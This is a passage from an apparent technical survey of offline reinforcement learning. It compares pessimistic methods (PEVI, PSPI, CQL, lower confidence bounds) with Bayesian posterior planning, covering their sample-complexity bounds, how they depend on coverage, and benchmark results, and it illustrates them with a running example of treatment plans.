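| Gap | 0.400 | 0.100 |

A valid penalty keeps e between 0 and 2Γ. The first part then can't be positive, and neither can the third, because PEVI always takes the action it rates highest. What remains is

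gap ≤ 2 · Σ E_π*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

so the gap depends on the penalties that the best policy would meet. The theorem has no coverage assumption, though the bound is useless if the best policy leads to states or actions with no records. The logged actions may follow any rule, even one that adapts to earlier outcomes, provided that rewards and next states come from the MDP in question and depend on the past only through the current state and action.

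For linear functions, the penalty is proportional to √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), the square root of the coverage measure from the dose example. With equal numbers of records at doses 0 and 2, the penalty at dose 10 is about nine times the penalty at dose 1. Jin and colleagues prove that in linear MDPs, no method can improve on PEVI's bound by more than factors of the dimension and horizon.

PEVI needs a stronger assumption than Bellman completeness. Subtracting the penalty can take a function outside the class F, so completeness for functions inside F isn't enough. Jiang and Xie point out that papers usually assume an exact Bellman step from any function, whether or not it is in F, gives a function in F. For a linear class, this amounts to assuming the process is a linear MDP.

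Penalizing each step separately can also be too cautious. Suppose a policy collects rewards over 20 steps, and the log's estimates of the average reward at each step have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.05. Subtracting two standard errors at every step lowers the estimated total by 2.0. The standard error of the total is 0.22, so a two-standard-error lower bound on the total would subtract about 0.45.

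### Version-space pessimism and PSPI

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism once, to the value at the start. This is the method described earlier for classes that contain the value function of every candidate policy. For each policy π, the planner keeps the functions in F with a small Bellman error on the log, a set that the literature calls the version space. It measures the error of a function f by how much better the best function in F fits the targets computed from f than f itself does. It then takes

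L(π) = the lowest starting value of π under any function in the set.

It returns the policy with the highest L(π). The earlier argument applies again, and Jiang and Xie give the resulting bound as

V(π_c) − V(π̂) ≲ V_max/(1 − γ) · √( C(π_c) · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ),

where Π is the set of candidate policies. The planner doesn't need to know C(π_c), which appears only in the analysis. A model-based version keeps all the models that fit the log about as well as the best one, and plans for the worst of them. Bayesian methods, which the next section covers, weight the models by probability instead.

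For the example log, a function is a table of four success rates. Suppose the planner takes the squared difference between each rate in a table and the observed rate, multiplies it by the number of episodes behind that observed rate, and keeps every table for which the results add up to at most 2.54. This set includes the true rates and gives each individual plan the same lower bound as before.

The results differ for policies that choose between plans at random. For an even split between usual-x and new-x, averaging their separate margins gives 0.145. The version space gives a smaller margin, 0.122, because setting both rates to their limits at once would fit the log too badly. The mixture with the highest lower bound chooses usual-x 83% of the time, new-x 15% and new-y 3% (rounded). Its lower bound is 0.571, above the 0.557 for usual-x, and its true success rate is 0.607. Including a small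 share of new-y helps because new-y has a high estimate and a 3% share adds little uncertainty.

Searching every policy this way is usually impossible. Xie and colleagues therefore give an algorithm, PSPI, that needs only a routine for finding the worst function for one policy at a time:

1. Start with a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability.
2. Find the function f in the version space that gives the current policy its lowest value.
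3. In each state, multiply the probability of each action by exp(ηf(s, a)), where η is a step size, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K policies. To act, pick one of them at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end.

If we treat the four plans as four actions, the first worst-case table is about 0.61 for usual-x, 0.42 for usual-y, 0.64 for new-x and 0.15 for new-y. New-y falls furthest because its five records only weakly limit how low its rate can be, and the policy then chooses it less often. If later policies choose new-x too often, the worst-case table lowers new-x instead. With small steps and many rounds, the average policy approaches the 83/15/3 mixture.

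The bound for PSPI has the statistical term above plus an optimisation term of order

V_max/(1 − γ) · √( log A / K ),

where A is the number of actions. More rounds shrink this term without any new records. They also enlarge Π, since each policy depends on the sum of all the functions found so far, and log |Π| can grow in proportion to K. Linear classes avoid this, because a sum of linear functions is linear. For such classes with few actions, Xie and colleagues need fewer records than an earlier penalty-based method by a factor of order d, the number of features. PSPI requires completeness for all the policies it may produce, whereas the exhaustive search requires it only for the comparator.

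### Conservative Q-Learning and other practical methods

Neither algorithm transfers easily to neural networks. Jiang and Xie explain that PEVI needs a reliable margin of error for every prediction, which is hard to get from a network, and that PSPI's search for the worst function is hard to tune. Practical versions of both use shortcuts that break the guarantees.

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds the penalty into the training loss. As Rawat presents it, each round minimises

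α · ( E[ log Σ over a of exp Q(s, a) ] − E[ Q(s, a) ] ) + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ],

where the averages are over the log and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term lowers the values of all actions, especially the highest, and the second raises the values of the logged ones.

With a separate value for each state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = average target − α · ( p(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1 ),

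where μ is the logging probability and p is the probability proportional to exp Q. The penalty is therefore large for rarely logged actions. In the state "after new", with α = 0.1, the value of y falls from 0.80 to 0.47. The value of x rises from 0.71 to 0.75, above its true rate of 0.70, so CQL does not give a lower bound for every action. Rawat notes that the theorem of Kumar and colleagues bounds only the average value under the policy.

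On the full log, CQL picks usual-x with α = 0.1 and new-y with α = 0.01. No value of α leads to new-x, since any α large enough to rule out y after "new" also rules out "new" at the start. The penalty depends on an action's relative frequency, not its number of records, so if the log grew a hundredfold with the same proportions, the penalty would stay the same unless someone reduced α.

Liu and colleagues gave the first sample-size analysis of CQL with function approximation. The analysis assumes partial coverage, Bellman completeness, and one of their conditions for limiting decision complexity.

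Batch-Constrained Q-Learning instead excludes any action whose logging probability is less than τ times that of the most common action. This rule has the same difficulty on the example log. To allow "new" at the start, τ must be at most 0.053, but to exclude y after "new", it must be above 0.111.

### How many records are enough

Rashidinejad and colleagues work out how the gap of LCB methods shrinks with the number of records N when C, the best policy's coefficient, is finite. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

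| Problem | Gap with LCB | Lower bound for any method |
|---|---|---|
| One step, one state, C ≥ 2 | √(C/N) | √(C/N) |
| One step, S ≥ 2 states | √(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N | The same |
| Many steps, C ≥ 1 + 1/N | √(SC/((1 − γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) |
| Many steps, C < 1 + 1/N | S/((1 − γ)⁴N) | The same as in the row above |

When the log comes almost entirely from the best policy, the gap shrinks like 1/N, so ten times as many records reduce it tenfold. Otherwise it shrinks like 1/√N, and the same increase reduces it by a factor of about three. LCB adapts to either case without being given C, except in one-state problems with C below 2. There, the expected gap from picking the most common action in the log shrinks exponentially with N, and LCB can't match this rate without advance information that C is in that range.

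In problems with many steps, the upper and lower bounds on the number of records differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9. With 100 states, C = 2 and a target gap of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, the upper bound is about 20 million records and the lower bound about 100,000, ignoring constant factors. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* removes the extra factor, and its bounds apply to both large and small target gaps.

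In all these results, halving the gap takes four times as many records once C is well above 1. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove a faster rate for a different objective, the reward minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, prove that a pessimistic form of Q-learning needs about

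η · H⁷ · S · A · C / ε

episodes, so halving the gap takes only twice as many.

The rate improves because the best regularised policy changes smoothly with the estimated values. Suppose two actions are equally good, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. If the planner overestimates one by δ, its policy shifts slightly towards that action and loses about ηδ²/8 on the regularised objective. With η = 1, the loss is about 0.00125 for an error of 0.10 and a quarter of that for an error of 0.05. Since the squared error typically shrinks like 1/n, the loss does too.

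Hao and colleagues also prove a 1/ε rate without pessimism, but the bound then includes a factor of exp(ηH(H + 1)), which is about 6 × 10⁴⁷ when η = 1 and H = 10. Without pessimism, the bound is therefore useful only for short horizons or strong regularisation.

The fast rate doesn't apply to the reward alone. With a uniform reference policy, regularisation can reduce the reward by up to H · ln(A)/η, and keeping that loss below ε requires η to be at least H · ln(A)/ε. Substituting this η into the pessimistic method's bound makes the bound proportional to 1/ε² again.

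### When the log does not cover the best policy

An LCB planner can improve on the logging policy even when C is infinite for the optimal policy. Suppose that, in a one-step problem, the logging policy chooses equally often between action a, which succeeds 60% of the time, and action b, which succeeds 40% of the time. It never tries action c, which succeeds 90% of the time. C is infinite for the optimal policy, which always chooses c, but with enough records an LCB planner will almost certainly choose a. Its success rate is then 0.10 above the logging policy's and 0.30 below the optimum. Some surveys draw too strong a conclusion from an infinite C. Rawat writes that if C is infinite for the optimal policy, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller gap than the logging policy's, and attributes this to Rashidinejad and colleagues.

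The proof allows this because the comparator can be any policy. "Always a" has a C of 2, so the planner can match it closely whatever c is worth. Jiang and Xie make the same point about their bound, and Rashidinejad and colleagues state that their results extend to arbitrary comparators. An infinite C for the best policy rules out only a general guarantee of closing the gap to that policy.

The logging policy is a comparator with C = 1, so a pessimistic planner should do at least about as well as the logging policy. Whether it can do better depends on variety in the log. If the logging policy always takes the same action in each state, no other policy has coverage, and no method can guarantee an improvement. In large state spaces, even coverage may not be enough, as the 2026 lower bound of Liu and colleagues shows for function classes that represent only Q*.

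### Optimistic rules have the same worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues question whether pessimism is really the best rule. They study bandits with a fixed number of records n_i for each action, and rules that pick the action with the highest

observed average + α/√n_i.

A negative α gives the lower confidence bound (LCB) rule, a zero α picks the action with the highest average, and a positive α gives the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. If α isn't too large in either direction, all of these rules provably have the smallest possible worst-case gap, up to logarithmic factors. That gap is of order 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of records of the rarest action.

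The example log shows why the rules are hard to rank by worst-case loss. UCB chooses new-y and loses 0.40 if new-y succeeds 30% of the time, while LCB chooses usual-x and loses 0.35 if new-y succeeds 95% of the time. The worst case over all environments includes both possibilities, and five records are too few to rule out either with confidence.

This is consistent with the results of Rashidinejad and colleagues, who consider only environments where C for the best action is below some limit. That limit excludes the cases where LCB does badly, which are those where the best action is very rare in the log. The advantage of LCB over choosing the action with the highest average therefore depends on assuming that the log covers a good action.

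UCB does better when the log contains many records of bad actions and few of good ones. Suppose two common actions have 495 records each and observed success rates of 0.25 and 0.20, while two rare actions have five records each, four of them successes. LCB picks the common action with the 0.25 rate because its lower bound is 0.18, while the rare actions have lower bounds of 0.09. UCB picks a rare action, which is the right decision if the rare actions' true rates are 0.60 and 0.70. In simulations with 100 actions, Xiao and colleagues found that UCB beat both other rules when the logging policy rarely tried the good actions and tried the rest equally often. LCB won when the logging policy favoured the best or tenth-best action.

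They also consider logs in which a random subset of the actions has unlimited records and every other action has one. With ten actions and five in the subset, their upper bound on the gap is smaller for LCB than for UCB in at least 99.6% of the possible subsets. With two actions and one in the subset, the guarantee covers only half of the subsets. In practice, clinicians and operators usually choose actions they believe are good rather than choosing at random, which favours LCB further. LCB is a poor choice where there is reason to think past practice was bad and the rarely chosen alternatives were better.

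Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline rule comes close to the best possible performance in every environment, even when there are only two actions and rewards are normally distributed. Such rules do exist for cumulative regret in online bandits. Any offline rule sets how large the difference in average rewards must be for it to choose the first action. A bias towards that action helps when it is the best one and hurts otherwise. So for any rule, there is an environment where another rule has a far smaller gap, even though that other rule's worst-case gap is also within a constant factor of optimal. For one choice of the constant in their theorem, the ratio of the two gaps is at least 15 with 100 records of the rarer action, and at least 189 with 400.

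These ratios can compare very small numbers. In the construction with 100 records of each action, a rule that picks the higher average makes a mistake in fewer than one in a trillion logs. The theorem shows that no method is universally best, but the earlier examples with few records matter much more for practical decisions.

Xiao and colleagues then give a criterion under which LCB does better than the other rules. They divide a rule's gap by the problem's difficulty, defined as the error in estimating the best action's value when that action is already known. For LCB, this ratio is at most a constant times √(log n), where n is the total number of records, while for UCB and the highest average it can exceed that bound by any factor. LCB is thus nearly optimal for someone who accepts a large gap when the best action is hard to evaluate but not when it is easy. The criterion doesn't show that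 everyone should have this preference.

LCB's prediction is also safer, because with 95% confidence the chosen plan does at least as well as its lower bound. In the example, LCB chooses a plan with a lower bound of 0.557, and the plan achieves 0.60. Choosing the plan with the highest average gives a prediction of 0.80, but that plan achieves only 0.30.

### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

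LCB maximises the lowest return that the chosen policy could have. A planner could instead minimise its largest possible regret, which is the gap in return between its policy and the best one. The two objectives select the same policy when the environment is known, but they can differ under uncertainty. Suppose one action always returns 0.50 and another returns between 0.45 and 1. LCB selects the first because its worst-case return is higher. But the regret from choosing the first could be as high as 0.50, while the regret from choosing the second is at most 0.05, so minimising worst-case regret selects the second.

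Maximising worst-case return and minimising worst-case regret also lead to different choices on the example log if the planner can randomise. Using the intervals in the first table, usual-x has the highest worst-case return, 0.557, and a worst-case regret of 0.443. A mixture of about 16% usual-x, 51% new-x and 32% new-y reduces the worst-case regret to 0.343, because it gives each new plan some probability in case that plan is excellent. However, the mixture's worst-case return is only 0.363. Its true success rate is 0.554, so minimising worst-case regret produces a larger actual gap here than choosing usual-x.

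Jiang and Xie treat the choice as a matter of preference, and advise judging an algorithm by the measure it optimises. This advice applies to the criticism above, because Xiao and colleagues use regret to judge a rule that maximises worst-case return. Someone responsible for patients may care most about avoiding a low success rate, and return is then the natural measure. A third option is to maximise the worst-case improvement over a fixed baseline policy.

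### Staying close to the logging policy

Many practical methods add a KL penalty instead of calculating confidence bounds, so that the policy stays close to the logging policy. If we treat the four plans in the example as single actions, the planner maximises

estimated reward − β · E_π[ log(π(a)/μ(a)) ],

and the solution gives each action a probability proportional to μ(a) · exp(r̂(a)/β). The ratio between the new policy and the logging policy can therefore grow exponentially with the estimated reward.

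A chi-squared penalty replaces the logarithm of π(a)/μ(a) with the ratio itself, so the penalty becomes β · Σ π(a)²/μ(a). This sum is the averaged coverage measure from earlier, so the penalty grows with the uncertainty of the policy's estimated value. Both penalties below use β = 0.02.

| Plan | Logging policy | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| usual-x | 90% | 1% | 82% |
| usual-y | 5% | 0% | 0% |
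| new-x | 4.5% | 9% | 15% |
| new-y | 0.5% | 89% | 3% |
| True success rate | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Always choosing new-y has an apparent advantage of 0.19 over usual-x. Its KL penalty is smaller than that, at 0.02 × ln 200, or about 0.11, but its chi-squared penalty is 0.02 × 200 = 4. The chi-squared policy is almost the same as the version-space mixture because both methods penalise the same sum. A KL penalty five times as strong would also hold new-y to 3%, but whoever sets the weight would have to know that a larger one was needed.

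The same problem occurs when developers train language models on human preferences. They fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to score well on it, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Past some point, the responses often get worse even as the estimated reward keeps rising, a failure called overoptimisation. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) traces part of this to poor coverage, because the language model moves towards responses for which the reward model had little data. The paper also points out that collecting new feedback during training reduces the problem, as the online theory predicts.

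Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this failure. Earlier work had shown that the performance of standard KL-penalised methods, like that of a planner with no safeguard, depends on coverage of every candidate policy. One of these methods is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues change one line of DPO so that its loss uses the probability ratio plus its logarithm instead of the logarithm alone. This adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, and they prove that the modified method needs coverage only of the comparator policy. The proof assumes a standard model in which each response has a score and people are more likely to prefer the response with the higher score. They also prove that no method can have such a guarantee for general preferences.

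A language model's whole response counts as one action in this analysis. In a process with many steps, a KL penalty has another weakness, which is that it controls only the action probabilities at each step. The ratios between the learned policy's probabilities and the reference policy's multiply across steps, so a ratio of 1.5 per step can reach about 3,300 over 20 steps.

Penalties for leaving the logging policy also bias the result. *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studies planners that learn a weight for each state-action pair, equal to the policy's occupancy divided by the data distribution. It gives a one-step problem with several states in which adding such a penalty makes the planner's gap to the optimal policy shrink more slowly than 1/√N, however strong the penalty is. A strong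 penalty keeps the policy away from the optimum even with unlimited data, while a weak one allows weights that don't correspond to any real policy. Replacing it with a squared penalty on the weights' inconsistency with a real policy recovers the 1/√N rate, including in processes with many steps. An earlier analysis of the regularised method had given a rate of N^(−1/6), at which halving the gap takes 64 times as many records instead of four times as many.

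## Planning with a Bayesian posterior fitted to the records

Lower confidence bounds handle thin data with a penalty. A Bayesian planner starts from a prior over possible environments, updates it on the log, and chooses the policy with the highest average value under the resulting posterior:

maximise over policies: E_{M ~ posterior}[ V(π, M) ],

where V(π, M) is the value of policy π in model M. The planner subtracts nothing for uncertainty. A plan that could be excellent or terrible counts the same as a plan that is certain to be average.

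In one-step problems, the planner needs only the posterior mean of each reward, but longer problems require whole models. Suppose a plan must pass the same uncertain step twice, and the step either always works or never works, with equal probability. The plan succeeds in one of the two possible models, so its posterior-average value is 0.50. A planner that first averaged the models would give the step a 50% chance each time and calculate a value of 0.25. Bayesian methods therefore draw one model from the posterior and keep it for the whole simulated episode.

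### Optimal on average, without coverage

If the prior correctly describes how environments arise, no other method of turning logs into policies has a higher average value than planning with the posterior. For each possible log, the planner picks the policy with the highest average value over the environments that could have produced that log, so no other method can do better when averaged over all logs. This argument requires no coverage assumption, so it holds even when the log contains no records of the best action.

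A Bayesian planner needs no extra correction for plans that did well by luck. New-y succeeded in four of five logged episodes, an observed rate of 0.80, but its posterior mean under a uniform prior is 0.714. If true success rates were uniformly distributed, plans with four successes in five would have an average true rate of 0.714. This holds however many plans the planner compares, because the posterior already uses the whole log.

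The planner's policy may still be far from the true optimum, because the gap in a particular environment can be much larger than the average. For new-y, the expected gap under uniform priors was 0.065, but the true gap was 0.40.

### The prior decides where records are thin

The table compares two priors on the example log. Beta(1, 1) is uniform. Beta(5, 5) favours rates near 0.50 and counts as ten imaginary episodes of each plan, five of them successes.

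| Plan | Episodes | Mean with Beta(1, 1) | Mean with Beta(5, 5) | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual-x | 900 | 0.610 | 0.609 | 0.60 |
| usual-y | 50 | 0.481 | 0.483 | 0.50 |
| new-x | 45 | 0.702 | 0.673 | 0.70 |
| new-y | 5 | 0.714 | 0.600 | 0.30 |

The planner chooses new-y, the worst plan, with a Beta(1, 1) prior and new-x, the best plan, with a Beta(5, 5) prior. The Beta(5, 5) prior supplies two thirds of the weight in the estimate for new-y but only about 1% for usual-x.

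The decision here is very sensitive to the prior, and few people could justify a prior precisely enough to settle it. Among priors of the form Beta(a, a), the planner chooses new-y when a is below 1.25, new-x when a is between 1.25 and about 22.9, and usual-x above that. Raising a from 1 to just over 1.25 adds about half an imaginary episode per plan and switches the choice from new-y to new-x, which has a true success rate 0.40 higher.

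Beta(5, 5) does well because new-y's true success rate is low. If that rate were 0.90, the uniform prior would lead to the best plan, and Beta(5, 5) would lead to one that is worse by 0.20. Five records of a plan are too few to show which prior is right for it. With 500 records of new-y and 150 successes, the posterior mean would be 0.301 under the uniform prior and 0.304 under Beta(5, 5), so the choice of prior would hardly matter.

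Knowing why clinicians made the logged decisions can help in choosing the prior. If they avoided new-y because they expected it to fail, a uniform prior overrates it, and the planner should use a lower one. If they avoided it only because it was unfamiliar, the case for a lower prior is weaker.

### Policies that go on learning after deployment

So far the chosen plan has stayed fixed, but the best policy under a posterior usually depends on history, because each outcome after deployment changes the posterior. The planner can compute such a policy offline as a rule that maps histories to actions, with no retraining later.

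In the earlier two-environment example, the logged action gives a reward of 1/2, and the unlogged action gives 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Over 100 episodes, a planner that always takes the logged action gets a total reward of 50 in both environments. A policy that tries the unlogged action once and then keeps whichever action is better gets 49.5 in the first environment and 100 in the second.

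*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* tests a noisier version. The log contains only one arm, which succeeds half the time, and the policy then makes 100 choices. A planner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always takes the logged arm, while the Bayesian policy explores the other arm before committing. The Bayesian policy does much better than the penalized planner when the unlogged arm is better, and slightly worse when it isn't.

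How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how long the policy will run. Suppose a planner with the Beta(5, 5) prior considers trying new-y on ten patients, then returning to new-x unless at least eight of them do well. Under its posterior, the trial would produce an expected 10 × 0.073 = 0.73 fewer successes than new-x and have a 23% chance of leading to a permanent switch to new-y. Averaged over all outcomes, the option to switch adds about 0.0065 to the success rate for each later patient, so the trial is worthwhile if more than about 113 patients follow. In the true environment, the trial would produce four fewer successes than new-x, and the policy would almost certainly return to new-x.

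Those are real patients, so this is online learning with a better starting point. It requires permission to experiment and outcomes that arrive in time to affect later decisions. In the running example, the only reward comes at the end of an episode, so the policy would have to retain information from earlier patients. By contrast, a robot that acts for 1,000 steps can learn within a single episode.

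Ni, Jain and colleagues argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that planners should prepare for this whenever a policy will keep improving after deployment. They want offline training to leave the policy with memory, some probability of trying uncertain actions, and the ability to correct itself. An action that offline training has almost ruled out may be hard to recover later, since further training often only reweights the policy's existing behavior. Their argument doesn't apply to a policy that must stay fixed, and they accept that an adaptive policy can remain averse to risk.

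### Bayes-adaptive tree search

Finding the best history-dependent policy is hard because the planner must account for every way the posterior could change. After 100 more patients in the running example, there are about 26 billion possible combinations of successes and failures across the four plans. The full problem, with the posterior as part of the state, is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

Guez, Silver and Dayan introduced a tree search for it in 2012 that samples futures instead of listing them all. Each simulation works as follows:

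1. Draw one model from the current posterior and keep it until the simulation ends.
2. At each history in the tree, choose the action with the highest value of average simulated return + c · √(ln N / N_a). Here N counts earlier simulations through that history, N_a counts those that took action a, and c sets the amount of exploration.
3. Use the drawn model to generate the reward and next state, and move to the longer history.
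4. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it and estimate the remaining reward with a simple default policy. Then update the averages along the path.

The planner chooses each action using only the history, not the model that was drawn. A good plan must therefore work across all the models that fit that history, and it can benefit from taking an informative action early.

Step 2 uses an upper confidence bound, but it explores only inside sampled models. N_a counts simulations, which add no new records. As the number of simulations grows, the search converges to the Bayes-optimal plan, apart from any error caused by cutting off long futures. That plan is best under the posterior but may not be best in the real environment.

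Chen, Chen and Schneider have since adapted the approach to offline planning. Their version, BA-MCTS, also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, so it doesn't test Bayesian planning without pessimism.

### Posterior-sampling policy optimisation

*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) gives a simpler method with a guarantee on the gap, called posterior-sampling policy optimisation (PS-PO). PS-PO repeatedly draws a model from the posterior and improves the current policy by one small step inside that model. A common choice for this step is the exponential update from PSPI, with action values taken from the drawn model instead of from the function in the version space that gives the current policy the lowest value.

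With that update and the four plans treated as single actions, the plans' probabilities depend on the sums of their sampled success rates over all rounds. Under the uniform prior, new-y's sum gains an average of 0.012 per round on new-x's. New-y has the highest success rate in only about 56% of single posterior draws, but after 1,000 rounds its sum is larger than new-x's with a probability of about 99%. Repeated sampling therefore leads to the plan with the highest posterior mean, which here is the worst plan.

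Uehara and Sun prove that, on average over the prior, PS-PO finds a near-optimal policy from a polynomial number of records. The proof assumes that the log gives single-policy coverage, meaning that C is bounded for a good comparator policy.

This condition is consistent with the earlier result that posterior-average planning is optimal without coverage. That result compares the planner with others that have the same log, while the PS-PO guarantee compares it with one that knows the true environment. Closing the gap with that better-informed planner requires records of what a good policy would do.

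Uehara and Sun also have a pessimistic method, which plans for the worst model that fits the log. Its guarantee holds in each environment, not just on average. They note that PS-PO has a weaker guarantee but doesn't require designing a penalty, which can be difficult for models more complicated than linear ones.

### The posterior information loss

Fellows and colleagues analyse the Bayes-optimal policy in a fixed true environment, without averaging over the prior. Their central quantity is the posterior information loss (PIL), which measures how badly models drawn from the posterior predict the next reward and state:

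PIL(π) = E_{M ~ posterior} E_{(s, a) ~ ρ_π}[ KL( true outcomes at (s, a) ‖ outcomes under M ) ].

Here ρ_π is a distribution over the pairs that π visits in the true environment. It gives more weight to early steps because an early error affects everything that follows. The bound on the gap is

gap ≤ 2R_max · max over π of √( 1 − exp( −PIL(π)/(1 − γ) ) ),

where R_max is the largest possible gap.

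The proof resembles the online proofs. Because the Bayesian policy has the highest posterior-average value, its gap is at most twice the largest difference between any policy's true value and its posterior-average value. That difference is small if the true environment and the posterior assign similar probabilities to future histories. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, also used in the combination-lock proof, bounds the difference using a KL divergence. The divergence for a whole history is the expected sum of its one-step divergences, which gives the PIL.

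If we treat each plan as a single action and use uniform priors, the PIL on the example log is 0.0007 for usual-x, 0.010 for usual-y, 0.011 for new-x and 0.51 for new-y. The bound uses the largest PIL, so the least-known plan, new-y, determines the result, as with all-policy coverage. The bound limits the gap to 1.27, which is uninformative because success rates can't differ by more than 1.

Averaging over the log instead lowers the PIL to 0.0042, because new-y makes up only 0.5% of the records. The formula then gives 0.13, well below the true gap of 0.40. This underestimate matters in practice because Fellows and colleagues estimate part of the PIL from the model's squared prediction error on the offline data. They point out that disagreement between sampled models can still indicate that a policy relies on poorly covered regions.

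### Where the 1/√N rate brings coverage back

Fellows and colleagues then prove that, for large enough N, the expected gap is at most

2R_max · √( 1 − exp( −c · d / ((1 − γ)N) ) ),

where d is the number of model parameters, N is the number of records and c is an unknown constant. For large N this shrinks like 1/√N, the best possible rate for regular models with finitely many parameters.

The constants can be large. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, reducing the bound to a tenth of R_max takes about 40,000 records per parameter, or four billion for a network with 100,000 parameters. Fellows and colleagues note that the effective number of parameters may be much smaller. They also say that such bounds describe a rate and have limited use for judging a particular dataset.

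The proof relies on local asymptotic normality, which roughly means that with enough records, the likelihood near the true parameters is shaped like a normal distribution whose width shrinks like 1/√N. The model must be smooth and include the true process, the prior must not exclude that process, and only finitely many parameter settings may fit it best. An extension allows models that don't include the true process, but its bound then contains an error that more records don't remove.

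The proof's sampling assumption reintroduces a coverage requirement. The proof measures how well parameters fit under ρ_π, the distribution of the policy being evaluated, and assumes that the average fit on the log converges to the same quantity. Fellows and colleagues say this holds automatically if the records are independent draws from ρ_π or come from a well-behaved Markov chain that converges to that distribution. If a different policy collected the log, the average fit generally converges to a different quantity. Since the bound takes a maximum over policies, a single log would have to match the distributions of policies that behave very differently.

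A standard large-sample calculation shows what happens when the distributions differ. Let I_D be the average information about the parameters in one logged record, and I_π the average information in a record from policy π. (Both are Fisher information matrices.) Then, averaged over logs,

PIL(π) ≈ trace( I_D⁻¹ I_π ) / N.

If the log follows π, the trace is d, which gives the d/N in the theorem. In the running example, the trace for a single plan is one divided by its share of the log. This is the plan's concentrability coefficient C, so its PIL is about C/N, which is 0.0011 for usual-x, 0.022 for new-x and 0.20 for new-y. The rate is still 1/√N for all three, but poor coverage makes the constant much larger.

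If an action never appears in the log, every success rate for it fits the log equally well, so I_D has no inverse and the approximation fails. Fellows and colleagues suggest that a prior can make such a matrix invertible, but a fixed prior adds the same information however long the log is, so it doesn't make the posterior converge to the truth.

Their experiments have the coverage the theory needs. They collected datasets with poor, medium and expert behaviour, and say that a dataset must include all three when the planner has no informative prior on the model. Where coverage is limited, they recommend a pessimistic prior or another way of keeping the policy close to the data.

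### Bayesian regret and pessimism in offline bandits

A planner that uses a posterior can optimise something other than the posterior average. According to Petrik and colleagues, most earlier Bayesian work on offline planning and bandits was pessimistic and chose the action with the highest lower confidence bound on reward. They instead minimise a high-probability upper bound on Bayesian regret, which is how far the chosen action's reward falls short of the best action's.

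These rules can lead to different plans from the same posterior. The table compares them on the example log with uniform priors. The last column gives the 95th percentile of each plan's gap under the posterior.

| Plan | Posterior mean | 5% lower limit | 2.5% lower limit | 95% limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual-x | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| usual-y | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| new-x | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
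| new-y | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Maximising the posterior mean selects new-y. Maximising the 5% lower limit selects new-x, and maximising the more cautious 2.5% limit selects usual-x. Minimising the limit on the gap selects new-x, because it is a strong plan even if new-y is good. Usual-x does badly here because new-y might be excellent.

Petrik and colleagues' algorithm, BRMOB, minimises upper bounds on this regret by convex optimisation and can return a policy that randomises between actions. They report tighter guarantees and better experimental results than earlier Bayesian methods for offline bandits. This is evidence against using lower confidence bounds when the goal is low regret, though a planner who cares about worst-case return may still prefer them.

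### Experiments without explicit pessimism

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, which shares its lead author with the position paper on adaptive policies, reports the largest test of the posterior average. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 neural networks on the log and treats them as samples from a posterior. It then trains a policy with memory, without penalizing uncertainty, on episodes that are each simulated by a single network.

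The paper compares NEUBAY with pessimistic methods on 33 datasets of simulated robot control. The scores below are averages on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and an expert 100. For Adroit and AntMaze, the comparison is with the best method that learns a model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
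| Adroit (robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (maze navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

A pessimistic method leads on each of the four benchmarks, though it is not the same method on all four. NEUBAY set new best average scores on seven individual datasets, and three of those improvements were statistically significant.

NEUBAY's results varied with the quality and coverage of the logged behaviour. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour. With medium-quality behaviour, it was among the best on 5 of 7 datasets with moderate coverage but only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. This pattern fits both the bandit example, where pessimism loses most when the logged actions are poor, and the sensitivity to priors on the example log. Where a narrow log leaves the networks unconstrained, their predictions depend on their design and random starting weights, which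 act as a prior that nobody chose deliberately.

Whole algorithms differ in many ways besides pessimism, so the paper also isolates its effect by adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and changing nothing else. On D4RL locomotion, small penalties made little difference, with average scores between 79.8 and 80.4, but the largest reduced the average to 57.4. On NeoRL, every penalty tested lowered the average. Some datasets still benefited greatly. For a one-legged hopping robot with medium-quality data, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty varied between datasets, so a fixed rule of always or never penalising would work poorly.

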